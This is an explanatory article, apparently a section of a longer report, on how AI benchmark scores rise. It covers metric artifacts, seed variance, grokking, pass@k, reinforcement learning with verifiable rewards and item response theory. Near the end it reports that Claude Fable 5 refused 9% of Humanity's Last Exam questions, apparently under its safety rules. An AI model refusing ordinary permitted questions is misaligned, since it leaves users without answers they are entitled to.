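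The effect was large on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, which is unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles. With log-likelihood, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 between score and compute. Only 40% did once the score also took the wrong options into account. Switching to the Brier score made little difference, but switching to accuracy lowered the correlations further. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns. These fluctuations also don't cancel out over a whole test, because moving probability from one wrong option to another changes accuracy only if one of them is close to overtaking the correct answer.

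Schaeffer and colleagues thus showed that a continuous metric isn't enough to make multiple-choice scores predictable, which qualifies the more optimistic reading of the 2023 results. They didn't measure how abruptly scores rise, and a rank correlation between model size and score doesn't show this. If four models of increasing size score 1%, 2%, 3% and 90%, the correlation is 1 despite the jump. Conversely, a score that wanders up and down in small steps has a low correlation but no jump. Their findings explain why log-likelihood can change smoothly while accuracy stays flat or varies erratically, but they leave open whether the ability to choose the right answer ever appears abruptly.

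### Models of the same size that succeed or fail

Most scaling charts show one training run per model size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained hundreds of small networks for *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* to find out what such charts can miss. Runs at each size used the same data and settings but different seeds. A seed is the number that determines the random starting values and the order of the training examples.

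One task was addition, with the digits written in reverse order and markers to help the network line them up. The networks trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. In the other task, counting, they trained on sequences of up to 30 items and were tested on sequences of 60. The researchers used 200 seeds per size for addition and 250 for counting.

At many sizes, the results were bimodal, with one cluster of failed runs and another of successful runs. On the counting task, one seed's scores rose steadily with size, while another seed's scores in the same experiment jumped from one size to the next. A chart with a single run per size could therefore have supported either side of the dispute.

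Let $q$ be the probability that a run succeeds, and let successful and failed runs score $a$ and $b$ on average. The average over all runs is

$$\text{average score} = qa + (1-q)b$$

As an illustration, suppose successful runs score 90%, failed runs score 5%, and the probability of success rises by 20 points with every doubling in size:

| Relative size | Runs that succeed | Average score | Most common score |
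|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 22% | 5% |
| 2 | 40% | 39% | 5% |
| 4 | 60% | 56% | 90% |
| 8 | 80% | 73% | 90% |

The average rises by 17 points each time, while the most common score jumps from 5% to 90%. A developer who trains one model at each size has a 54% chance of seeing a clean jump somewhere in the series and a 39% chance of seeing a larger model fail after a smaller one has succeeded.

The addition results followed this pattern. As networks got wider or deeper, the most common accuracy jumped at a certain size, but the share of runs above 20% accuracy rose gradually, as did the average accuracy of those runs. The exception was the step from two layers to three, where successful runs suddenly became possible. Networks with one layer never managed the longer sums at any width, despite perfect accuracy on sums of the lengths they had trained on. The experiment therefore revealed a sharp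 minimum size, but it was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so a single series of runs would probably have put the threshold too high.

These scores are exact-match accuracies, so the metric might have produced the clusters. But the clusters remained when Zhao, Qin and colleagues scored the networks by the largest loss on any token.

### The same test on a language model

Training a large language model from scratch 80 times would cost too much, so Zhao, Qin and colleagues approximated it by taking Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and replacing the last attention layer and the output layer with random values. They then trained the whole model further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture, with different random values each time.

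When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the smaller models scored near 0%. At 10%, the models split into one cluster near 0% and another at 25% or above. Beyond 20%, all 80 models scored around or above 25%. For the loss on MMLU answers at the 10% mixture, Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a distribution is from the closest one with a single peak, rejected a single peak at $p < 0.001$. By contrast, the loss on the training text had a single smooth peak. In some cases, including models trained on the 5% mixture, clusters appeared in the loss but not in accuracy.

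This is direct evidence that a continuous metric doesn't always turn a jump into a gradual rise. But the abrupt change was mainly in the models' ability to answer in the required format. The models near 0% failed to produce a valid option, while a model that always answered A, without knowing any of the answers, would score about 25% and belong to the upper cluster. Some models in the upper cluster scored above 25%, so they had also recovered some knowledge, though less than the original Qwen models had.

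The dip test is also weaker evidence than an empty interval would be. Its result can change under a nonlinear rescaling, because stretching one part of a scale can create or remove a second peak. The case for two distinct kinds of model is stronger here than the $p$-value alone would make it, because anyone can see in the outputs whether a model produces a valid option.

In a third experiment, networks learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fit both the correct English rule, which depends on sentence structure, and a simpler rule that depends on word order. On test sentences where the rules disagree, a network would score 100% if it always followed the structural rule and 0% if it always followed the word-order rule. Networks with three layers clustered around 70%, which means they applied neither rule consistently. With six layers, most networks consistently applied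 the structural rule and scored 100%, but some consistently applied the word-order rule and scored 0%.

That experiment also complicates the claim that success becomes more likely only gradually. When the researchers varied the training data instead of the network size, the average over 80 seeds jumped from near 0% to 80% once a tenth of the sentences favored the structural rule. An average can jump like that only if many runs change their outcome at nearly the same data mixture.

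Several features of the design limit what the results show about large models. Each addition or counting network was small enough to train within hours on one graphics processor. All 80 versions of a Qwen model had the same lower layers, so they varied much less than 80 independently trained models would. They were also relearning something the original model could already do. The smaller Qwen model went through its data twice and the larger one five times, so the extra training may partly explain why the larger model succeeded more reliably at the 10% mixture.

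### Abrupt changes within one training run

Researchers can also look for jumps by testing a single model repeatedly while it trains. The classic example is grokking, which Power and colleagues described in 2022. They trained small networks on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. The networks soon got every training example right but stayed near chance on new ones. Much later, their accuracy on new examples rose sharply.

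*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, describes later work on this finding. In grokking, the loss on new examples also stays high for a long time and then drops sharply, so a continuous metric doesn't remove the jump. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues worked out that the trained networks used trigonometric identities to do the arithmetic. From this they built progress measures, numbers calculated from a network's internals that change continuously as a mechanism forms. With these measures, they saw the mechanism growing throughout the flat period, while the network still relied on memorized answers. The jump came when the new mechanism took over and the network lost the memorized solution.

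A sudden change in behavior can thus result from gradual change inside the model, even when the behavioral score is continuous. But the progress measures gave no advance warning, because Nanda and colleagues could define them only after they understood the finished mechanism. They then applied the measures to earlier stages of training. Barez and colleagues warn that grokking experiments differ from language model training in dataset size, the number of passes through the data and the strength of weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small. They report that nobody has shown that the numerical results carry over to language models.

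The best-known example in language models concerns induction heads, parts of a network that look for an earlier occurrence of the current text and predict that the same continuation will follow. After the sequence A B C A B, for instance, they predict C. Olsson and colleagues tracked this ability by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a text with the loss on the 50th, which shows how much a model gains from the extra context. This difference is a continuous score, and it changed abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, just as induction heads formed. The overall loss curve showed only a small bump at that point. The window is short compared with a full training run, though the amount of text the model had seen doubled during it.

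Even here, the components may change more slowly than the total. Singh and colleagues, cited by Barez and colleagues, found in controlled experiments that many heads gradually developed induction-like behavior and that their combined effect produced the sharp transition.

The small bump also illustrates how an average can hide abrupt learning. If a model acquires a thousand narrow skills, each suddenly but at different times, its average loss will fall almost smoothly. In 2023, Michaud and colleagues proposed this as an explanation for smooth scaling curves. Chang and colleagues later tracked the loss on one million individual tokens through five training runs and found sudden rises and falls that occurred at consistent points across runs. In 2026, Kangaslahti and colleagues introduced POLCA, a method that breaks down the changes in loss on each example and groups examples with similar histories.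 Some groups corresponded to concepts that a model had learned abruptly, with no sudden change visible in the overall curve.

This makes a sudden rise on a broad benchmark harder to explain by abrupt learning. If a model learns each skill at a different time, its average score on a varied test should rise gradually. The average would jump only if the model learned many skills at once, or if it met a shared requirement, such as MMLU's answer format, that had been limiting its score on all of them.

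Some reports of hidden transitions are unconvincing. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained one network with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare letter by letter. Statistics such as average word length and the number of correct words led them to identify a transition from fragments to coherent words, although the loss curves showed no such change. But a word is correct only if every letter is right, so counting correct words is another form of exact match. A metric artifact would produce a sharp change in that count alongside a smooth loss. Their other statistics are less exposed to this problem, but with only one network, it is hard to tell whether the transition would recur.

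### Why frontier models are harder to test

None of these experiments involved a model near the current frontier. The largest model Du and colleagues trained had 32 billion parameters, and their threshold of 2.2 applies only to their mixture of text and their tokenizer. They also say further thresholds at larger scales aren't guaranteed.

The experiments also don't establish how common real jumps are. Zhao, Qin and colleagues cite 8% as the share of sharp improvements on BIG-Bench that remain emergent. That figure comes from the 2023 paper's count of hand-listed cases, and is roughly the share that appeared under metrics other than exact match and multiple-choice grade. The count didn't test whether those jumps would persist under a continuous metric.

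Looking for two clusters requires many training runs of the same model, but frontier developers release one finished model at a time. If GPT-6 Astra solves problems that its predecessors couldn't, outsiders can't tell whether a run with a different seed would have done the same. Successive releases also differ in data, training methods and harness, so comparing them doesn't isolate any one cause.

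A continuous score is hard to define for these systems. On a task like three-digit addition, researchers can calculate the probability that a model gives the one correct answer. On a FrontierMath problem, a model may write thousands of tokens before it submits an answer, and many lines of reasoning can lead to the right result. Researchers can't in practice add up the probabilities of all of them to get the model's exact chance of success, but they can estimate it by running the model on the problem many times and counting the successes.

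## How does the number of attempts change what a rise means?

If a model solves a problem in 3 of 100 tries, its chance of success on that problem is about 3% per try. Whether a benchmark counts the problem as solved depends on how many attempts the rules allow and how many must succeed. Changing either rule can move the same model's score by tens of points.

### From one attempt to many

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested Codex, an early OpenAI model that writes programs, on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. A program counted as correct if it passed all the unit tests, or automatic checks of what the program does. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each. When it had 100 attempts per problem and needed only one to pass, it solved 70.2%.

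The first figure is pass@1 and the second is pass@100. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, it fails all $k$ attempts with probability $(1-p)^k$, so for that problem

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, a measure called pass@100. Codex solved one HumanEval problem in 0.5% of attempts, which gives it a pass@100 of 39% on that problem.

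Researchers don't know $p$, so they have to estimate pass@k from a sample. If they make exactly $k$ attempts, each problem gives only a yes or a no, which makes the result noisy. Chen and colleagues instead make a larger number of attempts, $n$, and count the correct ones, $c$. They then calculate what share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts would contain at least one correct one:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

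Suppose one of 10 attempts is correct and $k = 5$. Half of all possible groups of five attempts include the correct one, so the estimate is 50%. Putting the observed success rate of 10% into the earlier formula would give 41%. Estimates made this way are too low on average, because overestimating $p$ raises the result by less than underestimating $p$ by the same amount lowers it.

Neither method helps when $c = 0$. A model that solves a problem 0.27% of the time has an even chance of failing 256 times in a row. When researchers call a problem "unsolvable" for a model, they usually mean only that the model didn't solve it in the attempts they ran. Small success rates also matter for forecasting because they may show progress before a benchmark score does.

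### Choosing an answer

Pass@k assumes that something can recognize a correct attempt. Unit tests can do this for programs, but someone who asks a model a hard math question usually has no such check and has to choose one answer.

One option is best-of-$k$, in which a selector, such as a second model that rates solutions, picks one of the $k$ attempts. The score then depends on the selector as well as on the model. A version of Codex with extra training solved 37.7% of HumanEval with a single attempt. When Chen and colleagues generated 100 attempts and submitted the one with the highest average log-probability per token, the score was 44.5%. Using the unit tests to select the attempt raised it to 77.5%.

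Majority voting submits the most common final answer. If a model gives the correct answer 40% of the time and no wrong answer more than 5% of the time, a vote over many attempts will almost always be right. If it still gives the correct answer 40% of the time but gives one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, the vote will almost always be wrong, even though pass@k is close to 100%.

A much stricter rule requires all $k$ attempts to succeed, which happens with probability $p^k$. This has the same form as the exact-match formula for an answer of $k$ tokens, and it also hides early progress. With ten attempts, the two extremes compare as follows:

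| Success per attempt | At least one of 10 correct | All 10 correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | about 0% |
| 10% | 65% | about 0% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | about 100% | 35% |
| 99% | about 100% | 90% |

Raising the success rate per attempt from 1% to 10% looks like a breakthrough under pass@10 but barely changes the score under the strict rule. Raising it from 90% to 99% barely changes pass@10 but looks like a breakthrough under the strict rule.

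### Reach and reliability

A benchmark's average score doesn't show how a model's successes are distributed across problems. Suppose one model always solves the same tenth of the problems and never the rest, while another solves every problem a tenth of the time. Both have a pass@1 of 10%. With 32 attempts per problem ($k = 32$), the first still scores 10%, but the second scores $1 - 0.9^{32}$, or about 97%.

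Now suppose a developer improves the second model until it solves every problem 90% of the time. Its pass@1 rises from 10% to 90%, but its pass@32 rises only from 97% to almost 100%. The model has become far more reliable on problems it could already solve some of the time. For the first model to make the same gain in pass@1, it would have to solve problems it had never solved before. Pass@1 alone doesn't show which kind of improvement occurred.

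GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 FrontierMath Tier 4 problems (13%) in each of two runs and eight (17%) across both, so it solved only four problems both times. Solving all eight every time would raise its score only to 17%, so greater reliability on those problems can't explain much of the later rise to 97.6%. But we can't conclude much about the other 40 problems from two runs, because a model with a 10% chance of solving each one per attempt would be expected to fail both times on 81% of them.

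Comparing scores at different values of $k$ can show a jump even when the model hasn't changed. Codex, for example, could appear to gain 41 points if its pass@1 were reported as the old score and its pass@100 as the new one. Even a small difference in $k$ matters, so it's worth checking whether a benchmark allows more than one attempt, as ARC-AGI does. Sampling settings also affect scores. For one Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because higher temperatures make attempts more varied, which helps only when there are many of them.

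### What happens over thousands of attempts

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) studied repeated attempts on a much larger scale in *Large Language Monkeys*, giving models up to 10,000 attempts per problem on mathematics and programming tests. With more attempts, Gemma-2B, a small Google model, rose from 0.02% to 7.1% on a set of competitive programming problems. Pythia-160M, an even smaller model, rose from 0.27% to 57% on MATH, a set of competition-style mathematics problems.

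Brown and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs. It fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best system at the time fixed 43% with one. The higher score doesn't show that the DeepSeek model was better, because it had 250 attempts at each bug and the benchmark's own tests picked out the ones that worked. Some of the extra attempts may also have passed by luck, because 11.3% of the problems had tests that gave inconsistent results for the same program.

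Most of the benefit of extra attempts disappears when there is no automatic way to check answers. On MATH, the share of problems that Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved at least once (pass@k) rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000. When majority voting or a selector model had to choose one answer from those attempts, accuracy rose at most from 40.50% to 41.41%.

More attempts don't always raise the score. All eight Pythia models scored zero on the competitive programming problems even after 10,000 attempts, perhaps because their training data contained little code.

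On many tests, the average score rose slowly over several orders of magnitude in $k$. This is odd at first sight, because the chance of failing any single problem, $(1-p)^k$, shrinks exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain the difference by the spread of success rates. If $p$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average share of unsolved problems after $k$ attempts is

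$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\,dp = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

That leaves 9% unsolved after 10 attempts, 1% after 100 and 0.1% after 1,000. A single problem with $p = 50\%$ has a 0.1% chance of remaining unsolved after only 10 attempts. The average falls more slowly because the easy problems are solved early and the very hard ones remain.

More generally, Schaeffer and colleagues prove that if the density of problems with a success rate of $p$ per attempt is proportional to $p^{b-1}$ near zero, the share of problems left unsolved after $k$ attempts eventually falls in proportion to $k^{-b}$. With $b = 0.3$, making ten times as many attempts only halves the unsolved share. Data from Pythia models on 128 MATH problems fit this account. The failure rate fell exponentially with more attempts on individual problems, but the average across problems followed a power law.

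A larger $k$ tends to raise the score gradually when success rates vary widely across the test's problems. The rise is steep only when most problems have similar success rates. For example, a model that solves each problem on a tenth of its attempts scores 27% at $k = 3$ and 97% at $k = 32$.

Brown and colleagues also found that models from the same family have pass@k curves with similar shapes, shifted sideways on a logarithmic axis, so switching to a better model in the family has roughly the same effect as multiplying the number of attempts. This suggests that the better models more reliably solve problems that the weaker ones could already solve occasionally.

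### What does reinforcement learning add?

The same question arises about the training method behind reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which brought large gains in mathematics and programming. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, a model attempts each training problem several times and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes the correct attempts more probable. A common version, GRPO, gives attempt $i$ the weight

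$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two of eight attempts are correct, each of those gets a weight of about $+1.7$ and each wrong one gets about $-0.6$. If all eight fail, no attempt stands out and the model learns nothing from the problem.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether RLVR lets models solve new problems. They compared trained models with the base models they started from on tests of mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Most of the base models had 7 to 32 billion parameters. With one attempt per problem, the trained models scored higher. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base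 model led by about 9 points with 128 attempts.

In a more controlled experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
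| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On an easier test, MATH500, pass@1 rose from 34.5% to 74.4% in the first 150 steps, while pass@256 rose from 96.2% to 97.2%. The base model had already solved nearly all the problems at least once in 256 attempts, so the rise in pass@1, seen alone, could be mistaken for a new ability.

The lists of solved problems show a similar pattern. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a block of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model hadn't.

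Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but narrows the range of problems they can solve. The evidence for the first claim is stronger. Three of the six training algorithms they compared gave a pass@256 on new problems equal to or slightly above the base model's, so the narrowing isn't inevitable. They also report that the base model assigns quite high probability to the trained model's solutions, but they checked this on only two problems.

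Distillation trains a small model on solutions written by a stronger one. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every $k$ tested, so pass@k can show when training widens the range of problems a model can solve.

A later study, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), concludes that RLVR improves behavior by changing which outputs a model produces, without changing how it internally represents errors in arithmetic reasoning. This supports Yue and colleagues, but it concerns only one kind of internal representation.

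### Do lucky guesses inflate the base model's score?

With enough attempts, random guessing can raise a score. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random would be right once in 1,000 tries on average. With $k = 1{,}024$ attempts per problem, it would guess the right answer at least once on about 64% of the problems.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore count an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. They call this measure CoT-Pass@K, after "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes before its answer. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, an RLVR model built on it, and had a smaller DeepSeek model judge each chain of thought several times. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues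 had found, but the trained model kept a clear lead on CoT-Pass@K for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, up to 1,024 attempts.

The AIME 2025 result is stronger evidence, because the competition took place after the base model's training data ended. But the effect was less apparent on Math-500 and AMC23, two easier tests, and absent on Minerva. The judge's grading may also be biased toward the trained model. Wen and colleagues require reasoning to be complete as well as accurate, which would penalize a base model that skips steps but reaches a correct solution. They checked some of the judge's decisions by hand, but on a smaller scale than the full experiment.

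To rule out lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues had removed AIME problems that a model could sometimes answer without any reasoning. That left 18 of 30, and the base model still caught up. They then read the solutions to the hardest remaining problems. Of the six with a clear verdict, the base model had solved five with valid reasoning at least once. Guessing also can't explain their programming results, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by accident. However, Wen and colleagues cite a study of the model AceReason-Nemotron that found a lasting advantage on programming problems after RLVR. Luck probably contributed to the base model's late catch-up on AIME, but it doesn't explain such catch-ups in general.

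Wen and colleagues also argue theoretically that if correct reasoning leads to a correct answer more often than faulty reasoning does, then rewarding correct answers will, on average, reward correct reasoning. This doesn't settle the dispute, because the model must already produce some correct reasoning for training to reward. The premise can also fail. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) examined RLVR on 40 kinds of reasoning task. On some, such as advanced geometry, the trained model wrote more steps that others could check and that affected its answer, but rewarding correct answers doesn't guarantee this.

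### Gains hidden by losses

A falling pass@256 doesn't rule out new abilities, because a model may learn to solve some problems while losing the ability to solve a larger number of others. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked for such gains in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which they trained on about 7,500 problems with eight attempts at each. Some test problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems stopped being solvable.

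Their explanation starts from how little pass@256 can gain from most of the training. The benefit of a small increase in $p$ is

$$\frac{d}{dp}\left[1-(1-p)^k\right] = k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

which is practically zero at $k = 256$ once $p$ reaches one in eight. Further training on such a problem makes the model repeat its favorite solutions without extending its range, and this loss of variety can hurt it elsewhere. Between the 5th and 20th pass through the training data, average pass@1 on two difficult tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

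*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the losses to problems that the base model rarely solves. If $p$ is 1%, eight attempts will all fail 92% of the time. Training can therefore commit the model to a wrong approach before a correct one appears.

Chance may explain some of the newly solved problems in the study by Chen and colleagues. A problem with a success rate of 0.27% has a one-in-four chance of looking unsolvable in one set of 256 attempts and solvable in the next. This is less of a concern in another of their experiments, where training only on problems that the model had just failed eight times out of eight raised its total pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests. With their final method, which gives these problems most of the weight, pass@256 didn't change on OlympiadBench, rose by 0.2 points on Minerva and rose by 10 points on AIME 2025, which is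 only three problems.

Chen and colleagues also find that part of the early gain in pass@1 from RLVR comes from putting the answer where the scoring program checks for it. When they counted a response as correct if any of its boxed answers was right, the base model's scores rose on every test.

Other researchers have argued that RLVR needs to run for longer. Wen and colleagues describe ProRL, a longer form of training. Its developers suspected that earlier experiments had covered a single subject and stopped before real exploration began. With ProRL, they reported new reasoning patterns, though also some loss in pass@k. Longer training lowered pass@256 in the experiments by Yue and by Chen, but both groups trained only on mathematics. ProRL's clearest gains came on puzzles that the base model had been bad at. So longer training may widen the range of problems a model can solve on unfamiliar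 tasks while narrowing it on familiar ones.

### From zero to solved

The clearest case of a new ability comes from a task designed to be unlike anything in the training data. For *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about sorting robots by the colored patterns on their tapes. They invented a programming language for it and generated new puzzles. Qwen3-4B-Instruct made 128 attempts at each of 100 test puzzles from one family and failed every time. Those 12,800 failures imply an average success rate below roughly 0.02%.

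Ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) made no progress, because there were no successes to reward. Training then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed, which produced a few complete solutions, though still under 1%. After training switched back to rewarding only programs that passed every test, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then climbed abruptly to nearly 100%.

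This sudden rise may have occurred because the model learns faster as it succeeds more often. Each training step used 48 puzzles with 16 attempts at each. At a success rate of 0.1%, fewer than one puzzle per step would, on average, yield a correct attempt to learn from. At 10%, about 39 would. The success rate should therefore stay nearly flat for a long time and then climb steeply. This rise is a change in the model itself rather than an artifact of the number of attempts, although partial credit might have revealed some of the progress earlier.

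The result refutes the claim that reinforcement learning can never take a model beyond what it could already do in a realistic number of attempts, but it doesn't show that this happens often. The training and test puzzles came from the same family, so one strategy may have been enough for all of them. In separate tests of transfer, Sun and colleagues found that trained models handled harder versions of familiar problems and some new combinations of skills, but did poorly on problems that needed a different kind of solution. The method also relied on partial credit, which is easy to give for programs and hard to give for mathematical proofs. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise argues that a model needs some outside structure before it can learn from rewards on problems it always fails, and proposes a curriculum to provide that structure.

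A model can go from never solving a problem to solving it without learning a new skill. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that a long chain of reasoning, like a long exact-match answer, fails if any part of it is wrong, so getting better at familiar steps can bring new problems within reach. A model that gets each step right half the time solves a 20-step problem about once in a million attempts, so it would almost certainly fail even at pass@256. If it improves to 90% per step, without learning any new kind of step, it succeeds 12% of the time and its pass@256 is practically 100%.

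Small differences between base models may also grow during training. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) analyzes a simplified model that has to choose the right operation at each step. If the base model chooses correctly often enough at the start, RLVR reinforces the right choice throughout training. If it doesn't, RLVR reinforces the wrong one, because bad reasoning sometimes reaches the right answer. Two base models just above and just below that threshold would score almost the same before training and very differently afterwards.

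## Why do scores on very hard tests stay near zero and then climb fast?

A model's chance of solving a problem depends on both the model's ability and the problem's difficulty. Item response theory, which psychologists developed to analyze school and intelligence tests, expresses this relationship as a formula. It implies that when a model improves steadily, its score can stay near zero for a long time and then rise quickly, even if the scoring rule, the number of attempts and the test conditions stay the same.

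### From ability to score

In the simplest version, a model with ability $\theta$ solves a problem of difficulty $b$ with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

This is a logistic function, which has the shape of a stretched S. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. A benchmark score is the average of these probabilities over all $n$ problems:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b_i)}}$$

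Suppose a developer releases a series of models, each better than the last by the same amount. The table compares their scores on two tests with the same average difficulty. Every problem on the first test is equally hard, while the difficulties on the second are spread evenly over a range of 20 units.

| Ability minus average difficulty | Score if all problems are equally hard | Score if difficulty varies widely |
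|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.8% | 30% |
| −3 | 4.7% | 35% |
| −2 | 11.9% | 40% |
| −1 | 26.9% | 45% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 50% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 60% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 70% |

When all the problems are equally hard, raising ability from −4 to −3 adds about 3 points to the score, while an equal rise from −1 to 0 adds 23. When difficulty varies widely, every such step adds 5 points, because each new model can solve a few more problems while others remain far too hard. So the same series of models could produce a sudden jump or a steady climb.

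A fuller version of the formula has two more parameters:

$$p = c + \frac{1-c}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

Here $c$ is the chance of guessing correctly, which is 0.25 on a four-option test and close to zero on FrontierMath. The parameter $a$ controls how strongly success depends on ability. If $a$ is 2 instead of 1, a model's chance of success rises from 1.8% to 98.2% over four units of ability instead of eight. Problems that need a long chain of correct steps may have a higher $a$.

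### Measuring progress in log-odds

Rearranging the simple formula gives

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \theta - b$$

The left side is the log-odds of success. A success rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has 2.2 and 99% has 4.6. The values are symmetric around 50%, so 10% has −2.2. Going from 1% to 2% adds about 0.7, and so does going from 50% to 67%, because both changes roughly double the ratio of successes to failures.

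If all the problems are equally hard, a steady rise in ability is a straight line when scores are plotted in log-odds, so plotting them this way is a simple check on a sudden jump. For example, a score that goes from 5% to 27% to 73% at equal intervals rises steadily in log-odds, from about −3 to −1 to 1. If the log-odds still bend upward, the logistic curve alone doesn't explain the jump.

The check has limits. When difficulty varies, the log-odds of the average score rise more slowly than ability. In the right-hand column of the table, a one-unit rise in ability moves the score from 45% to 50%, which adds only 0.2 to the log-odds. A straight line also shows only that progress was steady in log-odds, which may not be the natural unit of ability. Researchers can depend less on one test by fitting the formula to many benchmarks at once, as some general indexes of AI ability do.

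### Tests aimed just beyond current models

Scores on very hard benchmarks tend to start near zero because designers look for problems just beyond what existing models can solve. A new test that those models can already pass is of little use for measuring progress.

FrontierMath went through this cycle more than once. Yang-Hui He, a mathematician who wrote problems for Tier 4, describes its history in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026). Models solved about 2% of the original problems in late 2024. What became Tiers 1 to 3 had about 300 problems, at up to the level of a beginning graduate student. The organizers expected scores on these tiers to stay below 5% for years, but within months they were between 10% and 25%. In May 2025, Epoch AI flew thirty mathematicians to Berkeley to write harder problems, and the first models to try them scored near zero again.

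The cycle started again in May 2026, when Epoch AI gathered 500 mathematicians and physicists in five cities to write problems that nobody had yet solved. By autumn, AI systems working alone had solved five of 49, and people working with AI had solved five more. At the same time, the best models were scoring above 90% on Tier 4, which contains only problems with known answers that a computer can check. Because Tier 4 leaves out open problems, where results were much lower, its scores don't justify Yang-Hui He's conclusion that AI can solve a typical well-defined research problem 90% of the time.

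Some designers also use current models to filter out easier questions. The best-known example is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. Before human experts reviewed a submitted question, the developers tried it on several leading models and rejected it if the models answered correctly. When the exam came out in January 2025, the leading models scored below 10%.

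A filter like this lowers the first scores by construction, and it also guarantees some improvement later. Suppose a model's success rates on the submitted questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that its average is 50%. If the designers keep only the questions that it fails $m$ times in a row, its average success rate on those questions is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 p(1-p)^m\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^m\,dp} = \frac{1}{m+2}$$

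With $m = 5$, that is 14%. The model scored zero on these questions during the filtering because the designers removed every question it got right. If someone runs it again, it will score about 14% without having improved. A new model may gain even more, because the filter selects for the old models' particular weaknesses, which the new model may not share.

Filtering also increases the share of questions with wrong official answers. A model that answers such a question correctly appears to fail, so the question survives. If 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong official answers and models solve 80% of the other 950, the filter leaves 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones. The error rate rises from 5% to 21%, and human reviewers have to catch the faulty questions that remain. FutureHouse, a research organization that builds AI tools for science, estimated in 2025 that published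 evidence contradicts the official answers to about 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. The filter could have contributed, although hard questions are also difficult for people to check.

By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 53% on Humanity's Last Exam, the highest score so far according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. The model refused to answer 9% of the questions, apparently because of its safety rules. If refusals count as wrong, it got about 58% of the remaining questions right, and the refusals limited its maximum possible score to 91%.

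The same model scored 88% on Tier 4 that month, even though Tier 4 sounds harder. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam may rise more slowly partly because it covers many subjects and a wide range of difficulty. Refusals and uncorrected errors would also lower its scores.

### What a few dozen problems can show

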